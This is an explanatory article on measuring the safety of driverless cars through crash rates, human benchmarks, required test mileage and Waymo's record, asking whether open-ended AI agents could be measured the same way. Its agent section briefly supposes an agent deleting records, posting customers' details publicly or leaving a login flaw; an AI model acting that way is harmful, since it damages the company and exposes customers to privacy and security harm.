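# Statistical safety validation of automated vehicles, and why open-ended AI agents have no equivalent

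## What does it take to measure the safety of a driver?

Statistical safety validation is the attempt to show that a machine is safe enough for a given use by counting events, not only by inspecting its design. In a leading example, driverless cars, researchers divide the number of crashes by the distance driven and compare the result with the crash rate of human drivers in the same places. AI agents, programs that carry out varied tasks with computers and software tools, also sometimes cause harm, which raises the question of whether their safety could be measured in the same way.

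Suppose two fleets of driverless taxis each had ten crashes last year in which somebody was hurt. The first fleet drove two million miles and the second drove twenty million, so the first had 5 such crashes per million miles and the second had 0.5. Although the counts are equal, the first fleet is ten times as dangerous per mile.

### Rates, benchmarks and confidence

The outcome is the harmful event being counted, here a crash with an injury. The exposure is the amount of activity during which harm could have occurred, here miles driven. Dividing the number of outcomes by the exposure gives a rate. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gives a practical reason for preferring rates to counts: a growing fleet will have more collisions each year even while its rate falls.

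The numerator and denominator of the fraction both need careful definition. In the United States, the operator of a driverless fleet must report even slight contact if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Statistics on human drivers, however, come mostly from police reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes.

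Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, their rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Usually only one of the cars in a driverless fleet's collision belongs to the fleet, so the fleet's rate should be compared with the human rate per crashed vehicle. In this example, comparing it with the human rate per crash would make a driverless car that is as safe as a human driver look twice as dangerous. Nationwide, the human rates in 2022 were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

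A human benchmark is the rate at which human drivers produce the same outcome over comparable exposure. The exposure has to be comparable because crash rates vary by place. On Waymo's figures, which the company adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, people have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with a rate of four would be worse than the local drivers in Phoenix and better than those in San Francisco. The benchmark also depends on which drivers it includes. Waymo includes all drivers in the area, even drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to know whether its cars are safer than the current mix of drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would set a harder standard, but their crash rate can't be calculated because the traffic data don't list their miles separately.

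A rate based on only a few events may partly reflect luck, so statisticians attach a confidence bound to it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines this bound for a test that has produced no failures. Having 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure means that, if the true rate were above that figure, the chance of seeing no failures over the miles driven would be at most 5%. For example, a fleet with a true rate of three injury crashes per million miles would have about a one in twenty chance of driving a million miles without one, and a fleet with a higher rate would have a smaller chance. If a fleet has driven a million miles without an injury crash, three per million miles is therefore its failure-free bound, the highest rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence.

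This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the fleet's rate is below three. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief, held before the test, about how safe the car is likely to be and revises it using the miles driven. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", though people base decisions on both. Waymo's explanation for general readers is looser than theirs and describes 95% confidence as confidence that a result "is not due to chance". With either notion, measuring rare outcomes requires long records, and for deaths the usual estimate is hundreds of millions of miles.

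### The system and its miles

The vocabulary of automated driving comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Choosing the destination falls outside the definition. SAE grades automation from 0 to 5, and driverless taxis stand at Level 4, where the system does not rely on any human being ready to take over. (SAE also applies the term to Level 3 systems, which may call on a person to take over.)

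A Level 4 system does this only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and places it is designed for. Waymo's (2020) paper on its safety methods therefore ties any measurement of an ADS's safety to that system's domain. For example, the cities in Waymo's present data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rate nor the human benchmark provides evidence about snow.

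Developers usually begin in a new place with a trained driver at the wheel, and miles driven this way are easy to confuse with driverless ones. In 2020 Waymo reported more than 20 million "self-driving" miles, but only 74,000 of them, fewer than one in 250, were driverless. The company now publishes its rider-only miles, those with no human driver in the vehicle, which totaled 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

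The difference matters because the human in a supervised car may be the one who prevents a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates per mile in San Francisco. Supervised test cars crashed about as often as human Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, while those of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed significantly more often. The supervised rate pools cars from several companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a human driver. Still, a regulator who had seen only that average would have had little basis for predicting how Cruise's cars would perform without one.

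### Why disengagements are a poor measure

For years the most visible public statistic on test cars was the number of disengagements, occasions when the automated system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. California has required companies to report these events since 2014. The latest annual set published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) covers more than nine million test miles, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The measure is attractive because disengagements are far more frequent than serious crashes, so the data build up quickly, and because many of them are near misses from which engineers can learn.

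The disengagement count, though, depends heavily on the human driver's judgement. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed California's 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation. On average, human drivers initiated 86% of disengagements, sometimes out of caution, and only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description of what had happened. Zhao and colleagues point out that the count includes takeovers made only because the ride was uncomfortable, and misses dangerous moments that neither driver nor car noticed and that ended safely by luck.

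These errors are hard to correct for because they are not constant. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the vehicle has not changed. Zhao and colleagues describe a worse version, in which real improvement in the software makes supervisors less alert and less ready to believe that the car needs them. We would therefore expect the rate to fall if the car became safer, but also if the driver became complacent.

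The miles also differ in difficulty. A company that starts testing in heavy rain will probably see its disengagements rise even if it is making excellent progress, while a company that keeps to empty suburban streets can look very good. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the California figures as a standard case of data gathered for one purpose and used for another. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and the DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Ranking companies by these reports also does some harm, because it rewards a company whose safety drivers wait a little longer before they intervene.

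Even within one company, a long downward trend in failures is weak evidence about the safety of the car now on the road, because some software updates make a system worse. Zhao and colleagues observe that a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure came earlier than expected.

California has now dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) announced the approval of the new rules on 28 April. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Commenters on the draft had an interest in this narrower category, which they requested partly to avoid the burden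 of reporting routine takeovers. But Zhao and colleagues, at two British universities, had rejected the disengagement rate as a safety indicator six years earlier. The replacements that the DMV proposed in February also included hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, lasting half a second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Instruments can detect hard braking, but someone must still judge whether a takeover followed a malfunction.

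### An open-ended agent

An open-ended agent is an AI system that pursues goals given in ordinary language by taking many kinds of action with software tools. For example, a company might ask an agent to find and fix the fault that stops customers from resetting their passwords, and give it access to the program code, shared files, a work email account and the internet. The agent might read the complaints, search the code, look up an error message on the web, install a software component that a stranger wrote, rewrite part of the login page, run some tests and email the support team that the job is done. Nobody specified those steps in advance, and the agent might take quite different ones on a second attempt. Its next task could be unrelated, such as making a spreadsheet.

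It may all go well, but the agent could also delete records it has misclassified as clutter, or paste customers' details into a public forum while asking about the error. It could fix the login page in a way that lets intruders in, and the company might not find out for a year, or ever. Some of these harms would be obvious the same afternoon, but for others it is hard to say who would count them, or whether to divide the count by tasks, hours, individual actions, or something else.

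Lin and colleagues briefly mention that their questions about driving data also apply to autonomous agents. They don't work through an example with agents, and they say that how far their scheme applies to other fields needs further investigation.

### Six conditions

A crash rate describes the past. Using it to predict harm, and to judge whether people would have caused more or less, requires further assumptions. Lin and colleagues list the ways data can fail to match a claim, and Zhao and colleagues state what the usual statistical model assumes. Together, their work gives six conditions.

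1. The outcome is countable. Different observers would agree on whether it had happened, and somebody records it when it does. An airbag deployment is a good outcome in this respect.

2. Risk is roughly proportional to the unit of exposure, so that twice the miles bring about twice the expected crashes. Miles meet this only loosely. Koopman (2023), a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, gives US road deaths as 0.86 per 100 million miles in urban areas and 1.65 in rural ones. Crashes of all kinds, on the other hand, are generally more frequent per mile in the denser parts of a city. Which miles are the risky ones depends on the outcome.

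3. There is a benchmark: someone has counted the same outcome, over comparable exposure, for the people who would otherwise do the work. One can predict harm without this. One cannot say whether the prediction is good news.

4. The system stays the same. The simplest models assume a finished version of the car, whereas developers keep updating theirs, and a rate earned by last year's software belongs to last year's software unless there is reason to think the new version no worse.

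5. The conditions of the test resemble those of use. For a car this means the same operational design domain and a similar mix of roads, traffic and weather within it.

6. The events are near enough independent, so that a crash in one mile leaves the chance of a crash in any other mile unchanged. Cars that run the same program share its faults. If a flooded underpass defeats one of them, it may defeat nine more that evening, and those ten crashes carry much less information about the fleet's general safety than ten unrelated ones would.

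Zhao and colleagues grant that constant risk and independence may not strictly hold for cars, but defend them as acceptable approximations in many practical cases. The conditions can therefore be met to different degrees, in driving as elsewhere. The remaining questions are which of the six conditions driving meets, and how closely, and which ones an open-ended agent could meet if its developers set out to measure its safety.

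## Where does the figure of hundreds of millions of miles come from?

The figure comes mainly from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a short report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record alone could show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark for human drivers was the US death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without killing anyone. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance was only 0.014, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how deadly the cars were.

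### A record with no deaths

Kalra and Paddock begin with the best case, a fleet that never kills anyone. Let R be the chance that a car gets through one mile without a death. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the chance of getting through n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. For cars exactly as deadly as human drivers, R is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, the distance must be long enough to leave such cars only a 5% chance of a clean record. For any confidence level C, the condition is R^n = 1 − C, which rearranges to

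n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With C at 0.95, n comes to 275 million miles.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. It follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If m events are expected on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 5% when m is about 3 (more precisely, 2.996). A record with no events therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced three or more events on average over the same distance. Human drivers average three deaths in about 275 million miles. More generally, n miles without an event give an upper bound of 3/n events per mile, which is why a million miles without an injury crash gave a bound of three per million miles in the earlier example.

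The 95% confidence level is a choice, and the required distance depends on it. At 99% confidence, the distance rises to 423 million miles. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use for components, it falls to 64 million, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The urban rate mentioned earlier, 0.86 deaths per 100 million miles, is probably a fairer comparison for city taxis, and it would require 348 million miles without a death. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) had already reported a figure of 300 million miles, credited to a calculation by Smith. That calculation used 99% confidence and counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes instead of people killed, so its closeness to RAND's number is partly a coincidence. The two figures have the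 same order of magnitude because both kinds of event are about equally rare.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. It would not prove a 20% improvement, a figure that appears elsewhere in RAND's results. Showing that the cars' death rate is at least 20% below the human rate would take 344 million miles without a death. Even a fleet that was 20% safer would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 9% chance of no deaths.

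### Estimating the rate and detecting an improvement

Since real fleets will eventually kill someone, Kalra and Paddock also ask how many miles it would take to estimate a death rate with reasonable precision. When the expected number of deaths is large, the actual number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, so with x deaths the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

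They then consider a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and ask how far it must drive to show that it is safer at all. There are two ways to go wrong here. A test may pass a fleet that is no safer than people, which 95% confidence limits to a 5% chance. It may also fail to recognise a real improvement. The chance of recognising one is the test's power, and researchers commonly ask for 80%. The formula is

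n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the fleet's. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The result is 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would kill about 124 people and the fleet about 99, a gap of 25 deaths when chance alone typically moves the fleet's count by about 10. Without the power requirement the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but then the test would miss the improvement half the time.

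If a fleet's true rate were 20% better than that of human drivers, 11.3 billion miles would give it a good chance of showing that it was better by some amount, but would not prove that the improvement was as large as 20%.

Injuries and crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so the same questions take far fewer miles. RAND's results for all three outcomes are:

| What the miles must show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
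|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events, at 95% confidence | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has useful evidence about deaths. But the injury and crash columns depend on incomplete human reporting. All three columns also treat the human rate as constant and exactly known, although the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that allowing for this uncertainty would raise the required mileage further.

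RAND converts the miles into years by imagining 100 cars that drive day and night at 25 miles per hour. This fleet would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", pointing out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that RAND was asking how to justify mass operation before it begins, when nobody has 100,000 automated cars on the road.

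Both are right, because the number of miles depends on the statistics and the number of years depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo has collected this much evidence, with 271.3 million rider-only miles, but it did so largely by carrying passengers. Koopman (2025) calls the RAND paper dated, partly because every software update may invalidate the evidence from miles driven before it.

### What each death costs

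A single death does not ruin a fleet's case, but it does make the case longer to prove. With one death on the record, we need the distance at which cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. On the Poisson formula this chance is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. Human drivers would kill 4.74 people in 435 million miles. The same method gives the distances for larger counts:

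| Deaths on the fleet's record | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the required test distance, the second adds 142 million and the third adds 134 million. The amount added by each further death falls slowly towards 92 million miles, the average distance that human drivers cover per death.

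These distances are valid only if the company fixes the length of the test in advance. Suppose it instead plans to declare success at 275 million miles if nobody has died, and otherwise to check again at 435, 578 and 711 million miles, stopping the first time the record is good enough. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then have about an 11% chance of passing, not 5%, because it gets four attempts. The table also assumes that deaths are independent, which is false when two people die in the same crash. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths avoids that problem, but the human benchmark must then also be a rate of fatal crashes.

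### Much safer cars need far fewer miles

RAND's figure of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers. If the cars are much safer, it takes fewer miles to show the difference.

A fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers would have 0.218 deaths per 100 million miles. After 275 million miles, it can pass only if nobody has died, which has a 55% chance. After 435 million miles, it can pass with up to one death, which raises its chance of passing to 75%. After 578 million miles, it can pass with up to two. The expected number of deaths by then is only 1.26, so its chance of passing is 87%, above the usual target of 80%. The exact answer for this fleet is therefore about 580 million miles, roughly a twentieth of RAND's most quoted requirement.

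RAND's formula gives a different answer, 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet that never killed anyone would need 275 million. The error arises because the formula uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, in place of the Poisson distribution. The two agree well when the expected count is large, and Kalra and Paddock reserve the bell curve for cases with more than 30 expected events. Their 20% example meets that condition with 99 expected deaths, but the 80% example has only 0.4.

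The approximation puts the upper limit on a fleet's expected number of deaths at x + 1.645√x, where x is the number observed. With no deaths the limit is zero, however few miles the fleet has driven. With one death it is 2.645, whereas the exact limit is 4.74. Dividing 2.645 by the human death rate gives 243 million miles, which is fewer than the exact method requires of a fleet with no deaths. This mistake appears in a comparison table by Zhao and colleagues, which lists 243 million miles as the "classical" requirement after one death.

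The two methods diverge more as the cars get safer:

| True improvement on human drivers | RAND's formula | Exact Poisson test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

All the figures in this table assume 95% confidence and at least 80% power. Even with the correction, RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take 26 years to drive the required 578 million miles. The correction makes more difference to a large commercial service, which could cover that distance in a few years. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles even by RAND's formula. "Hundreds of millions of miles" is therefore a reasonable estimate for cars that are far safer than human drivers but much too low for cars that are only slightly safer, and nobody knows before the test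 which kind they have.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had faced this problem with aircraft more than twenty years before RAND's report. The most critical equipment in airliners usually had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. Testers running one such computer would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once. A single failure would still give them only a very rough idea of the rate.

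Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways of avoiding such a test. One is to repair each fault as it appears, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. They tried this with published data on a small program whose failure rate had dropped steeply as programmers removed its faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but faults become harder to find as they become rarer, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

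The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. That figure depends on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Without that assumption, engineers have to measure the joint failures directly, which requires the same impossibly long test.

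Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the user's side. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, how likely is it to survive a further time t? They used Bayesian statistics, with an observer who begins in a state of ignorance and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. The clean record makes high failure rates less believable, and averaging the chance of survival over the rates that remain gives

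chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

After RAND's 275 million miles without a death, this observer would give the fleet a 95% chance of driving the next 14 million miles without one, a 50% chance of driving the next 275 million, and a 9% chance of driving the next 2.75 billion. At 2013 traffic levels, Americans drive 275 million miles in about 50 minutes. These odds are consistent with RAND's 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate. At the human rate, one would expect three deaths over the next 275 million miles.

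Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a test of feasible length can add little to confidence in a very low failure rate. Someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe before the test that it will run for a million. The basic point was more than two decades old when RAND's report came out, and Strigini (2021) calls it "not news" in a set of lecture slides.

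The lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the level of confidence wanted. Later writers sometimes credited the 1993 paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, a reading that Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject as absurd in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers have lowered the limit by making much longer simulated tests practical, though the results are only as trustworthy as the simulator.

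### Starting from what engineers already believe

The RAND calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because any developer of a driverless car would take precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it goes on the road. He thinks it is better to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Zhao and colleagues, including Strigini, answer it with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, a statement of how plausible every possible death rate is before the test. Few engineers could justify so much detail, and when deaths are very rare, the details they invent can determine the result. Even the apparently neutral choice of treating all death rates as equally likely affects the result, giving almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues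 instead ask for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars meet a stated engineering goal. They then use whichever complete prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the cars' safety.

In the main example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and are 90% confident that they have achieved it. They want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The least favourable prior gives a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is safe enough are therefore 9 to 1 before any driving. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1.

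Driving 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's requirement, is enough to do this. Cars that just met the developers' goal would complete that distance without a death 99% of the time, and cars as safe as human drivers would do so 47% of the time. A record with no deaths is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the cars meet the goal as if they only match human drivers.

With weaker initial confidence it rises again. Zhao and colleagues give the distances for 10% and 90%, and their formula supplies the other two:

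| Confidence, before any driving, that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row is correct but unhelpful. Someone who is already 95% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers is at least 95% sure that they are as safe, and so does not need a road test. The same clean record can also leave two people disagreeing widely. After 69 million miles, the developer who began 90% sure is 95% sure, while a regulator who began 10% sure is only 19% sure. They still disagree mostly because of what they believed beforehand, since a fleet no better than human drivers would have produced the same record almost half the time.

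The method is therefore only as good as the argument for the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one such argument might come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and does not depend on machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. The history of similar systems might provide another. But a 90% belief that a new car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a much stronger claim than the one the road test is supposed to establish, and they accept that justifying such strong beliefs "requires investigation". Their method does make the belief explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

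A death makes the result even more sensitive. In the example with 90% initial confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula, but only from 275 million to 435 million under the classical one. The jump is so large because their formula also depends on a belief about the best safety record that current technology could achieve. They set this at one death per million billion miles, a rate at which cars doing all of America's driving would kill one person every 330 years or so. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which any cars that meet the goal are this safe. Such cars would almost never kill anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that the cars don't meet the goal, and it takes an enormous number of miles without another death to restore the lost confidence.

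If the best achievable rate were one death per trillion miles instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Switching between these two remote possibilities therefore changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles. Showing by road testing alone that a fleet met even the higher of these two death rates would take about 3 trillion miles without a death, which is about as far as all vehicles in the United States travel in a year.

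## What do the driverless miles driven so far show?

Nearly all the usable evidence comes from one company, Waymo. Its latest data release covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. For each outcome, Waymo publishes the percentage difference from human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. The approximate counts below are calculated from those two figures.

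| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |

The counts include every such crash, no matter who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo.

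### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The largest reduction is based on the fewest events, so it needs the most careful interpretation. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, a reduction of 94.8%. If human drivers would have had E serious crashes and Waymo had x, then E − x = 55 and x/E = 0.052, so E = 58 and x = 3.

How far might luck have helped? The bounds in the RAND calculation were one-sided, because they only ruled out rates that were too high. Waymo uses a two-sided interval, which also rules out rates that are too low and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper end is the average number of crashes, m, at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer:

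e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

The solution is m = 8.77. The lower end is 0.62, at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human one, a reduction of 85% to 99%. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have less than one chance in a billion billion of a record this good.

Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for the low count, but missing crashes might be. Waymo includes a crash in this row only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. It marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so some serious crashes may be missing. If there were ten instead of three, the upper end of the interval would rise to 18.4, which is still 68% below the benchmark. The benchmark could also be wrong, especially in San Francisco, which contributes about 33 of the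 58 expected crashes. Excluding San Francisco leaves one crash, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers.

### Building the human benchmark

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method behind these figures. The researchers all work for Waymo but used public data. They took police crash reports from 2022 and official estimates of the miles driven in the same counties, then removed freeways, heavy vehicles and motorcycles, because driverless taxis at the time were passenger cars on ordinary streets. These exclusions raise the human crash rate. Nationally, passenger cars have 19% more police-reported crashes per mile on surface streets than on all roads combined.

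They also counted crashed vehicles, and found five publications that had wrongly compared a fleet's rate with a human rate that counted crashes.

Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, is an example of how the injury benchmark is calculated. In 2022, police there recorded 30,791 passenger vehicles in injury crashes on surface streets over 24.9 billion miles of driving, or 1.24 vehicles per million miles. Dividing by 0.68, to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, raises the rate to 1.81.

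This correction raises Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%, and it is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes from national data, including a telephone survey, and reporting habits may differ between cities. The rows for serious injuries and airbags use no correction, so any human crashes missing from the police data there make Waymo look worse than it should.

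The next step is to adjust the human crash rate for where the cars drive. Chen and colleagues' *Dynamic benchmarks* does this by weighting the rate in each small area by the fleet's miles there. In San Francisco, the weighting raises the rate for injury crashes from 5.82 per million miles countywide to 6.71, the figure Waymo now uses. The adjustment can also lower the rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that an early San Francisco test area had a lower human crash rate than the county, while the areas that the later commercial service used had a rate more than 30% higher.

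Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, and those in which it was legally parked, because police records would not list the car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a case from October 2025 in which a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane, and an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. On this account nothing hit the Waymo, so the crash would not appear in the comparison even though the Waymo helped to cause it. Including such crashes for Waymo alone would also be unfair, because nobody counts the human drivers who cause a crash and drive away untouched.

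Much of this is now standard practice. *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), introduces the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, fifteen recommendations for such studies. Researchers at IIHS, which American car insurers fund, wrote the checklist with others from universities, insurers and the industry, including Waymo. It covers the choice of comparable data and openness about methods. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which can mislead. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks like the same improvement as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first cuts crashes per mile by 25% and the second by half.

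### What kinds of crash remain

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The pattern has held as the mileage has grown. By June 2026, Waymo had been in 15 intersection crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have been in 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes with an injury, at 88 against 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

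In most Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, another vehicle seems to have hit the Waymo. Understanding AI read the company's reports on 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Reports written by Waymo may be less reliable, but Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found much the same pattern in the points of contact coded in federal crash files. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

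A car that brakes unexpectedly could lead to such crashes. After a three-vehicle collision in Denver in August 2026, two drivers said a Waymo had stopped for no reason, while Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited one of the drivers for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Waymo's rates include the crash whichever account is correct.

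### Two outside checks

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents the most independent test so far, a study led by Eric Teoh, who also co-wrote the RAVE checklist. The researchers took the crash reports that all the driverless companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes. They judged from the damage and injuries that an ordinary person would have reported about 22% of these to the police.

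Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of about 4 for human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure deserves little weight because the sample was small and Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. Waymo's own data now cover 21 million miles in the Austin area and show 84% fewer injury crashes, though that is a different measure from police-reportable crashes.

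San Francisco's weak result may be partly due to incomplete crash data for human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues warn that some Californian police forces send the state few or none of their reports on crashes without injuries. In their figures, 68% of the vehicles in San Francisco's police-reported crashes were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Maricopa County. San Francisco's minor crashes are more likely to be missing from the records than to be rare. If the IIHS comparison has the same gap, it makes San Francisco's human drivers look safer than they are.

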